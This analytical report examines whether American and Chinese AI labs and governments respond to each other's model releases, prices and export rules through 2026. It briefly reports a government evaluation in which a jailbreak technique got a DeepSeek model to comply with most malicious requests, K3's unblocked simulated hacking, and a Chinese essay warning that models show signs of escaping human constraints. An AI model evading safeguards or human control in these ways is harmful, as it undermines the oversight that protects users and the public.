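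American and Chinese labs learn from each other, though unevenly. Epoch AI observes that the companies with the most computing power have produced many of the most important new techniques, including reasoning models. Most of those companies are American, but American labs also learn from Chinese models. Sun thought that almost all research on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might owe something to R1. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged that it based one of its main products on Moonshot's K2.5. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text from K2.5 to train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

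American companies generally have legal permission to learn from Chinese open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, Lambert thinks. OpenAI, by contrast, began showing more of its models' reasoning in February 2025 because of R1.

OpenAI's change completed what is probably the best-documented cycle between the US and China. DeepSeek saw from o1 what was possible and released R1 with its reasoning visible, and OpenAI then revealed more of its own models' reasoning. The cycle took 147 days from o1-preview to OpenAI's change, far longer than the week or two in which people usually look for a response.

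## Competition at home as the rival explanation

The most serious objection to the idea of a US–China cycle is that labs respond mainly to competitors in their own country. This is largely true of Chinese labs. American labs also seem to watch one another more closely than they watch China, but domestic rivalry doesn't fully explain which models they made cheaper in 2026 or why OpenAI published open weights.

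### The argument from domestic rivalry

The argument has four premises:

1. A lab responds most to the competitors that could take the most revenue from it.
2. Those competitors are usually in the same country.
3. A release or price cut that follows a foreign model usually follows a domestic one as well.
4. When both came first, the domestic model is the more likely cause.

If all four are true, most sequences that look like reactions between the two countries are really domestic.

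Revenue figures support the claim that each lab's main competitors are domestic. OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost ten times as much as the six leading Chinese labs combined, so OpenAI could lose far more business to Anthropic than to all six. American and Chinese labs compete even less in China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells its models.

It is less certain that the largest competitor has the most influence on prices. Prices depend on which customers might leave and where they would go, and the same American lab can have a domestic rival for one product and a Chinese rival for another.

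Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, makes a broader version of the argument in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. He writes that "the race to AGI that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*), and he doubts that China is trying to win such a race. He also describes the story of a US–China race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this description with approval.

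Ó hÉigeartaigh's reasons concern Chinese priorities and money. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of the government's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon and that the government's main aim is to spread AI through the economy. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of his co-authors on a later paper notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

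This is a good argument against the idea that both countries are racing toward AGI, but it has limited bearing on release dates and prices. DeepSeek can undercut OpenAI without trying to reach AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that Chinese open models had already changed American companies' decisions about open weights, including OpenAI's. The argument also fits the Chinese government better than the labs, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, as Transformer notes. Ó hÉigeartaigh was also writing in 2025, before Chinese models took over much of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter.

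### OpenAI against Anthropic and Google

Altman gave the clearest sign of domestic price rivalry on July 14, 2026, two days before Moonshot released K3. Chang reported that Altman wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol was already "half the price" of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price". A quarter of Fable's price would have been $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output, less than Moonshot later charged for K3. Altman had therefore suggested a price below K3's before K3 was on sale, and the competitor he named was American.

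Chang's article also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models, but that was the reporter's explanation, and the quoted parts of Altman's post refer only to Anthropic. The newspaper's summary of the offer as a 75 percent cut is misleading because Altman was comparing Sol with Fable. Sol's own price would have had to fall by 50 percent for input and 58 percent for output.

OpenAI's next move is harder to explain by rivalry with Anthropic. If Anthropic had been the main concern in July, Sol would have been the obvious model to make cheaper, but OpenAI left its price unchanged when it lowered others 16 days later. It did not go below a quarter of Fable's price until September 22, with GPT-6 Sol. The deepest July cut was to Luna, which competed with both DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's small models, so domestic competition could still explain that cut, with Google as the rival instead of Anthropic.

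OpenAI declared its "code red" of December 2025 in response to competition from Google. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, to very good reviews. On December 1, Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

DeepSeek released V3.2 on December 1, the same day as the memo, so OpenAI cannot have drawn up a company-wide change of priorities in response to that model. A timeline with only one lab from each country could easily make GPT-5.2, released on December 11, look like a reply to V3.2. It is less clear whether Google's model changed GPT-5.2's release date. Press reports said that OpenAI had moved the launch up from later in December, while Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, denied that the code red was the reason for launching that week.

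The closest match in time came on September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all at lower prices than the models before them. Neither company could have prepared a launch in response to the other's that same day, though either could have heard about the other's plans from a shared customer or cloud provider and adjusted its date or price. The timing may also have been a coincidence. OpenAI had released its largest GPT-6 model earlier that month and had sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, so smaller versions of GPT-6 were due.

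Caijing's *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战* (2026) gives several reasons for the low prices. Chinese open-weight models were putting steady pressure on both companies, Anthropic wanted more customers before a stock market listing planned for the fall, and OpenAI hoped to revive its growth after a slow start to the year. The last two reasons are domestic, but they aren't reactions to a rival. A company that needs to impress investors might cut prices even if no competitor had done anything new. Ruling out China as the cause of a price cut therefore doesn't show that another American lab caused it.

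### Chinese labs against one another

The release date of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max is one of the better examples of a reaction to a domestic competitor. Alibaba launched the model at the start of the Lunar New Year holiday in January 2025, little more than a week after DeepSeek released R1. Most people in China were off work, and Reuters took the unusual timing as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek had put on its Chinese competitors.

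Alibaba also compared Qwen2.5-Max directly with DeepSeek's V3, the natural comparison because both were general-purpose models rather than reasoning models like R1. Alibaba must have trained the model well before R1 came out. It probably reacted by launching during the holiday, about a week earlier than if it had waited until people were back at work. Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba kept the model's weights private.

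DeepSeek was also at the center of the Chinese price cuts of 2026. After it released V4 and made its discount permanent, other Chinese companies lowered their own prices:

- Xiaomi cut the price of MiMo-V2.5 by up to 99 percent in late May.
- Tencent cut the price of its Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70 percent in June.
- MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models.
- Alibaba offered 50 percent off Qwen3.7-Max.
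- ByteDance introduced a smaller version of its Seedance 2.0 video model at half the standard version's price.

Xiaomi's cut is the most convincing reaction of the five. *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026) describes it as a response to DeepSeek, and at 99 percent it was too large to be a routine adjustment. Xiaomi's model handled 1.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the following week, at least 11 times as many as the week before, but usage would have to grow a hundredfold to keep revenue the same. Xiaomi apparently valued the new users more than the income, and it can afford to because it also sells phones and cars.

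Some of the later changes had other likely causes. Jiang (2026) writes in *AI for less* that the May cuts led other labs to follow, but also that Alibaba tied its discount to June's annual 618 shopping festival. ByteDance's offer was a new, smaller video-generation model, so it did not compete with V4. Analysts also told Jiang that costs were falling and that Chinese models had become similar in ability. Customers care more about price when models are similar, and lower costs make cuts easier, so some of these companies might have lowered their prices that summer without V4.

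American labs probably did not cause any of these cuts. OpenAI had just doubled the output price of its leading model, so American prices were rising while Chinese prices fell.

### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Stock prices are another source of evidence on who competes with whom, because investors lose money if they misjudge which companies a new model will hurt. Taboga compared the markets' reactions to R1 and K3, measuring each change from the first day's close to the last day's close in a window. The table lists indices and then companies, with the largest falls after K3 first.

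| Index or company | R1: January 24–27, 2025 | K3: July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World semiconductor stocks | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX (US-listed chip stocks) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| World technology stocks | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World stocks | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
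| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies suffered the worst losses. Chipmakers lost the most after R1, when DeepSeek had reported very low training costs and investors worried that labs would need fewer chips than expected. Moonshot made no such claim about K3. Taboga thinks investors saw Moonshot as one more credible supplier of near-frontier models at existing prices, which is mainly bad news for companies that sell similar models.

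Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted images and video as input. K3 threatened both distinctions, and neither company had much else to sell. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they can earn money from them through cloud services, apps and devices. Their shares fell only slightly or rose.

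However, Artificial Analysis paid 3.4 times as much to run its tests on K3 as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was also more than five times as fast, so customers who had chosen Zhipu for price or speed had little reason to switch. Investors may have cared more that Zhipu no longer made the best open model. They may also have expected Moonshot to go public, which would give them another Chinese AI lab to invest in.

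These returns do not isolate the effect of the releases, because companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and the July window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to remove these effects, and he warns that the falls are not even upper limits on how much the releases lowered stock prices. For example, if good earnings news would have raised a stock by 4 percent and it fell by 5 percent, K3 could have lowered it by 9 percent.

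The windows are also somewhat arbitrary, because Taboga chose them to match the days when market commentators had reported a reaction. The January window runs from a Friday to a Monday and covers one day of trading, while the July window covers two. The futures for OpenAI and Anthropic trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers and sellers can move the price.

Comparing each company with its sector roughly corrects for broad market moves. NVIDIA fell 7.9 percentage points more than the SOX index after R1 but 1.2 points less after K3, so its July loss looks like part of the general fall in chip stocks. Zhipu fell 30.7 points more than world technology stocks. A broad sell-off cannot explain a gap that large, although other news about Zhipu could.

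Zhipu and MiniMax had not yet listed their shares in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt their share prices as badly as K3 did. Going by the July figures, investors seem to have seen K3 as a greater danger to Chinese labs than to American ones. But investors were judging future profits, and a company can lose value without changing its plans. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 Flash 41 days after K3, but no public evidence connects that decision to Moonshot.

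### When domestic and foreign pressure combine

Domestic and foreign competition can both be necessary for a price cut. Suppose that by keeping its old price, an American lab would lose $6 million a month in sales to Google and $5 million to DeepSeek. A cut would prevent those losses but cost the lab $9 million a month in revenue from customers who would have stayed anyway. The cut is therefore worthwhile only if the lab faces both rivals, which makes it a reaction to Google as much as to a Chinese lab.

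If DeepSeek and Google were each taking $10 million a month from the lab, either loss alone would be enough to make it cut its price. The lab would then have cut its price without DeepSeek, and also without Google, so by the usual counterfactual test it reacted to neither. That conclusion is plainly wrong, because competition caused the cut.

A foreign rival can bring forward a price cut that domestic competition would eventually have produced. Suppose the lab's losses to each rival start at zero and grow by $1 million a month, and it cuts its price when its total losses reach $9 million. With only a domestic rival, it would cut after nine months. Adding a foreign rival brings the cut forward by four and a half months. Something similar may have happened with Luna, whose original price OpenAI would probably have had to lower before long anyway.

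A foreign release can also start a chain of domestic reactions. If Chinese prices contributed to OpenAI's July cuts, and those cuts persuaded Anthropic to drop its planned price rise for Sonnet 5, then Anthropic was responding to an American lab but would not have done so without the Chinese models. Anthropic's decision would count as domestic if only the most recent trigger were considered. The same can happen in the other direction. DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's o1 what was possible, and DeepSeek's R1 then probably led Alibaba to launch Qwen2.5-Max during a holiday.

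Domestic price wars also lower prices for customers abroad. Xiaomi seems to have cut its prices because of DeepSeek, but anyone on OpenRouter could use the cheaper model, including American developers. American labs gained another cheap competitor, even if Xiaomi wasn't thinking about them. This is the main weakness in using domestic rivalry to dismiss the influence of one country's labs on the other's. Even if competition within China explains why Chinese models became so cheap, those low prices still help explain what American labs did next.

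### Data that could separate the two

Researchers could estimate the two effects from a complete record of releases and price changes by labs in both countries. For every lab and every day, the record would need to show whether the lab had released a model or cut a price, and which comparable models its rivals had released in the previous week. A simple model of the daily chance that a lab acts is

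chance = p × d^D × f^F × j^(D×F).

Here p is the chance on an ordinary day. D is 1 if a domestic rival has released a comparable model in the past week and 0 if not, and F is defined the same way for foreign rivals. The multipliers d and f measure how much each kind of release raises the chance, and j measures any extra effect when both have occurred.

Suppose p is 2 percent, d is 1.5 and f is 1.2. If the two pressures simply multiply, a lab that faces both has a 3.6 percent chance of acting on a given day. If such labs actually act on 5.4 percent of days, j is 1.5, and the two pressures reinforce each other. If f and j are both close to 1, foreign releases make little or no difference, and the argument from domestic rivalry is right.

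The most useful days follow a foreign release but no domestic one. If each country's labs make 30 notable releases a year at random times, about a quarter of all days qualify. A lab that releases ten models a year would release only two or three on such days by chance, so researchers would have to combine data from many labs over several years.

They would also have to account for common causes, such as a new chip that makes models cheaper to run in both countries. Releases whose dates are set by something unrelated to the other country's labs are especially useful for this. Chinese labs seem to time some launches to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as Zhipu did in July 2025 and Moonshot probably did with K3. If American labs cut prices more often after these launches than at other times, falling costs would be a less likely explanation. Two launches are too few for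 a firm result, but the conference takes place every year, so more cases may follow.

The US government had Fable 5 temporarily withdrawn from sale in the summer of 2026, which reduced the competition OpenAI faced from Anthropic while DeepSeek's prices stayed the same. OpenAI's records of the discounts it offered business customers before, during and after the withdrawal could show how much its pricing depended on Anthropic. Records of where customers went when they left Luna before July 30 would also help. If most moved to Gemini, the cut was mainly a response to Google, and if most moved to V4 Flash, it was mainly a response to DeepSeek.

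## How each government has responded to the other country's models

Governments also respond to foreign AI models, mostly with export rules, bans, tests and speeches. A state-to-state reaction is an act that a government would not have taken, or would have taken differently, without the other country's models or policies. For example, a ban on DeepSeek's app counts if R1 prompted it, while a subsidy for a domestic lab counts only if a foreign model or policy did.

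The evidence can be the reason officials gave, the timing, or a change from what they had already planned. Agencies often publish reasons for their rules, but American officials lose little by citing China, so a stated reason proves little on its own. Timing is even weaker evidence than it is for labs, because governments often take months to act. If Chinese labs make ten notable releases a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the 90 days before any given rule is

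1 − e^(−10×90/365) ≈ 92 percent.

A change of plan is the best evidence of a response. Several actions that look like responses to R1 lack this evidence, because officials or companies had begun work on them before it came out.

### American responses to R1

President Trump responded to R1 on January 27, 2025, seven days after its release and on the day technology stocks fell. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reports that he called it "a wake-up call for our industries" and welcomed the prospect of spending less on AI. His remarks did not commit the government to any action.

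David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 model proved that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's rules on AI safety. Trump had rescinded them on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have been the reason for the decision.

Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and other companies to build data centers, also wasn't a response to the model release it followed. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, a day after R1 came out, but a project of that size takes more than a day to arrange, and construction had already begun at the first site in Texas.

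Bans on government use are much better examples of a reaction, because they name DeepSeek and officials had little reason to consider such bans before its app became popular. Texas banned the app from state devices on January 31, and a week later two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices.

A general federal ban took much longer, coming 637 days after R1's release. On October 19, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order did not name Moonshot, which had released K3 three months earlier, so it was not aimed at the newest Chinese threat.

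US officials have also considered limits on private companies. On July 8, 2026, Engadget's Daniel Cooper, citing CNBC, reported that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI. K3 came out eight days later. By the end of the month, a senior Republican senator was urging the administration to adopt a coordinated strategy against China's growing influence in AI (IANS, *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*, 2026). K3 may have prompted the senator to write, but the government was already concerned before the model's release. Restrictions would be difficult to enforce because, as the House Homeland Security Committee found in November, much of the American economy's use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

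### The chip rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The main changes from January 2025 on were:

| Date | American act | Effect on Chinese access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | Publication of the AI diffusion rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision to rescind the diffusion rule | Looser |
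| July 2025 | Decision to let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| September 29, 2025 | Extension of controls to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter |
| November 10, 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Looser |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Looser |
| June 2026 | Guidance on chips for companies with Chinese headquarters | Existing limits confirmed |
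| November 16, 2026 | New limits on overseas data centers | Tighter |

Chinese models improved throughout this period, while the rules went back and forth. If officials had mainly been responding to those models, the rules should have moved more consistently in one direction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before R1's release, too early to be a response to the model. The rule's docket number, 250107, apparently refers to January 7. The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, to keep chips from reaching China indirectly. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but this control would not have applied to an open-weight model like R1.

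Of the chip rules, the H20 license requirement is the most likely to have been a reaction to R1. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier controls, and leading members of Congress asked for limits on it ten days after R1, citing DeepSeek. The government told Nvidia in April that it would need a license. Jin and colleagues note that the requirement led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. But officials had been considering such limits since the Biden administration, so R1 probably helped an existing proposal. The government reversed course within about three months, although Chinese labs had not become any weaker.

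The clearest state-to-state cycle of the period concerned trade rules instead of AI models. Under the affiliates rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and its commerce ministry listed the American rule among its grievances. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and both governments agreed to suspend their measures for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on November 10, 42 days after the original rule. China had probably drafted such detailed controls in advance, so the American rule may have mainly affected when China announced them.

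### Selling the H200 to China

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). DeepSeek had released V3.2 a week earlier, but a strong new Chinese model would be an unlikely reason to sell China better chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia supplied 1 million H200s to American customers,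 it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

In the background to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited American leadership in AI and named no Chinese model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). This suggests that the administration was thinking about who would supply China's chips. A Chinese lab that buys Nvidia chips has less reason to buy from Huawei, and the Chinese government seems to have understood this too. Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If so, China was reacting to an American policy that would have given its labs more computing power.

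### The data center rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can avoid some export controls by renting computers in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on this in June 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) advises exporters to keep applying for licenses for the transactions the guidance covers, but says legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

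On November 16, BIS went further with a 132-page rule that requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centers and exporters must also check whether customers have owners in countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. BIS said it wanted to make it harder for companies from those countries to train advanced models on American chips.

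That purpose makes the rule a response to Chinese AI development in general, but a scandal at Nvidia had more influence on its timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over reports of affairs, including one with a Chinese business associate. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the resignation to fears that China could reach Nvidia's chips through rented data centers. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited". Officials cannot have written its 132 pages in a week, so they had probably already been working on it, and the scandal gave them a reason to finish.

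### The AI Action Plan and official tests

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on January 23, 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1 but before the stock market fell. He gave his advisers 180 days, until July 22, and they published the plan on July 23, so R1 had little to do with its date.

The plan, like the release of o3-mini, was already scheduled before R1 came out, but R1 probably influenced the details of both. The plan encouraged American open-weight models and directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Officials would have had much less reason to set up such an evaluation program before R1.

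CAISI published the first evaluation on September 30, 2025, covering R1 and two later DeepSeek models, and presented it as a response to the Action Plan. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates".

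Later evaluations have fit that message less well. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models on tests CAISI had chosen in advance, but looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose.

CAISI has also become much faster:

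| Model | Release | Evaluation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | Under two weeks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |

Some of the difference comes from the scope of the tests. The first evaluation compared seven models on 19 benchmarks, while UK AISI and CAISI examined only K3's hacking skills. K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The results came out four days before Moonshot published the weights, so outsiders had some warning of K3's abilities before anyone could download it.

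### Xi's meeting, state money and "AI Plus"

China's leaders praised and funded their own labs after DeepSeek released R1, but little of this was a response to American models. On February 17, 2025, Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The government had been trying to reassure private business for months and had published a draft law to protect it in October 2024, so Xi might well have held the meeting without R1. Liang's invitation probably did depend on R1, but it was a reward for DeepSeek's success rather than a response to an American model.

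Some of the state funding also predates R1. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) on January 17, 2025, three days before R1's release and four days before the Stargate announcement. In March, China's economic planning agency announced a larger venture capital fund, meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies over 20 years.

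On January 23, two days after the Stargate announcement, the state-owned Bank of China pledged at least 1 trillion yuan in financing for the AI industry over five years. The size and timing are consistent with a response to Stargate, but no public statement connects the two, and a bank is unlikely to design a five-year program in two days. At most, Stargate probably led the bank to announce the program earlier than planned.

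Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, in March 2024, ten months before R1. The government published detailed guidelines in August 2025, a month after the American Action Plan. The guidelines call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", a goal that Jin and colleagues link to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015.

### China's statements to the world

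China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, three days after the American plan. Commentators compared the two because the American document was called *Winning the Race* and the Chinese one stressed international cooperation. The Chinese government could have adjusted the wording or Li's speech in those three days, but it probably could not have written the whole plan. Li presented it at the opening of the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, whose date the organizers had set well in advance, and it developed ideas from an initiative China announced in October 2023.

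Xi opened the 2026 conference himself, a day after K3's release, and called for open-source development and international sharing, but this policy again predated the model. The commerce ministry responded much more directly that summer, when it rejected specific distillation accusations from American labs and officials.

In November 2026 the planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered this the strongest language on existential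 risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The most capable models are American, so the essay may partly be a response to them, though no public evidence ties it to a particular release. The essay is still relevant because a government alarmed by a rival's models might ask for limits on AI instead of trying to build it faster.

### Has either government set a model's date or price?

No public evidence shows that either government ordered a lab to release a model on a certain day or charge a certain price because of a foreign rival. Both governments can affect these decisions indirectly. Chinese labs must pass a security review and register before they offer a chatbot to the public, so officials can delay a launch in China. The Shanghai conference probably influenced K3's release date, but Moonshot had commercial reasons to want the attention.

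The US government had Claude Fable 5 temporarily withdrawn in June 2026, the clearest case of officials deciding when customers could use a model. However, Anthropic had already chosen the release date and price.

Governments can lower prices through subsidies without ordering labs to cut them. If electricity made up 20 percent of the cost of running a model and a local government paid half the electricity bill, the lab's costs would fall by 10 percent. That saving would account for only a small part of a price cut like DeepSeek's 75 percent reduction on V4 Pro.

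### How quickly firms and governments respond

American labs generally respond to a Chinese release within days or weeks, while binding government measures take months. The table lists the main possible responses to R1 and K3 and how many days after each release they came. Some were probably not reactions to the model they followed.

| Release | American labs | US government |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 3: promise of free access to o3-mini; 11: o3-mini; 197: gpt-oss | 7: Trump's remark; 79: H20 license requirement; 253: CAISI evaluation; 637: federal ban |
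| Kimi K3 | 8: Claude Opus 5; 14: GPT-5.6 Luna price cut; 25: Meta's Muse Glimmer | 6: distillation accusation; 7: hacking evaluation; 123: data center rule |

The speed of a response depends as much on the kind of act as on who takes it. A president can comment on a model as quickly as a company can change a price. OpenAI took more than six months to publish open weights after R1, longer than the US government took to restrict H20 exports. Governments seem slow mainly because their most important measures require legal drafting, agreement between agencies and sometimes a vote in Congress.

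Governments can act faster when the work is nearly finished. BIS issued the data center rule as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual public comment period. A lab can similarly release a model sooner if it is already in final testing.

Slow responses also tend to address models that have already been replaced. By the time CAISI published its evaluation of R1, DeepSeek had released several newer models, including V3.1, the best of the three that CAISI tested. A lab would have had time to respond to R1 and then to several of its successors.

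### A contest of states or an American story?

The House Homeland Security Committee describes the competition as a contest between governments. It concluded in November 2026 that China's distribution of open-weight models is a deliberate strategy, supported by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. The committee chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well.

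China's industrial plans and public funds give this view some support. The comparison with Huawei is weaker, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the Chinese lab withdraws its support. The committee replies that a model may have security flaws that ordinary tests miss, which is a reasonable concern about any model from an untrusted supplier. It also says that China has begun to turn adoption into income. Moonshot's restrictions on companies that sell access to K3 could be taken as an example, but a private lab that needs money would want the same terms even if the state hadn't asked for them.

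Rendall and colleagues see the race as largely an American narrative and write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar case. The dates support them on one point, because American officials were talking about a race before R1. In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program to develop AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Trump was still describing AI as a race in September 2026, when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

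China's official emphasis on cooperation and practical uses is consistent with this account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that is behind has good reason to call for sharing, and Chinese leaders may have ambitions they do not discuss in public. Their actions are a safer guide. They have funded AI heavily and tried to reduce their dependence on American chips, but no known act of the Chinese government responded to a particular American model in the way that the DeepSeek bans and CAISI's tests responded to Chinese ones.

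American officials have mostly responded to Chinese models, while Chinese officials have mostly responded to American export controls, trade rules and accusations rather than to American models. These responses could form a cycle only if a Chinese model led to an American restriction that then changed what Chinese labs build.

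## Cycles that run through firms and governments together

A reaction can pass from a company to a government and back. Three chains of this kind run through chip controls, government review of new models, and lobbying. Each has some well-documented links, but none is complete. The one closest to a full cycle would slow Chinese releases.

### Why the combination matters

Reactions that would fade among firms alone, or among governments alone, can grow if the two feed each other. Let F be the strength of the firms' latest reaction and G the strength of the governments'. Suppose that each group carries over 0.7 of its own last reaction and adds 0.4 of the other's:

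next F = 0.7F + 0.4G

next G = 0.7G + 0.4F

The two lines add up to 1.1 × (F + G), so the total grows by 10 percent each round. Without the 0.4 terms, each group's reactions would shrink by 30 percent each round. The table starts with a reaction of 1 by firms and none by governments.

| Round | Firms, without governments | Firms, with governments | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
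| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

These hypothetical numbers illustrate how a researcher who studied only companies could find the 0.7 and wrongly conclude that the race was dying out. Nobody has measured the real values.

The links must also work in both directions. If firms add a share c of the governments' last reaction and governments add a share d of the firms', the long-run growth factor is 0.7 + √(cd). With c at 0.4 and d at 0.2, the factor is about 0.98, so the reactions slowly fade. If d is zero, the factor is 0.7 however large c is. Similarly, a one-sided response cannot escalate in Richardson's model.

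The next table marks each link in the three chains as documented if records or people involved connect the two events, plausible if only the timing and motives fit, and missing if no public evidence supports it.

| Chain | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | US controls → DeepSeek's designs | Documented |
| Chips | DeepSeek's designs → R1's low price | Plausible |
| Chips | R1 → American firms and officials | Documented |
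| Chips | Chinese models → US limits on overseas computing | Plausible |
| Chips | US limits → slower Chinese releases | Documented, but mostly as a forecast |
| Review | Chinese release → US order on Fable 5 | Missing |
| Review | US government → dates of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Documented |
| Review | US restrictions → K3's release | Missing |
| Review | K3 → argument against oversight | Documented |
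| Review | That argument → a changed rule | Missing |
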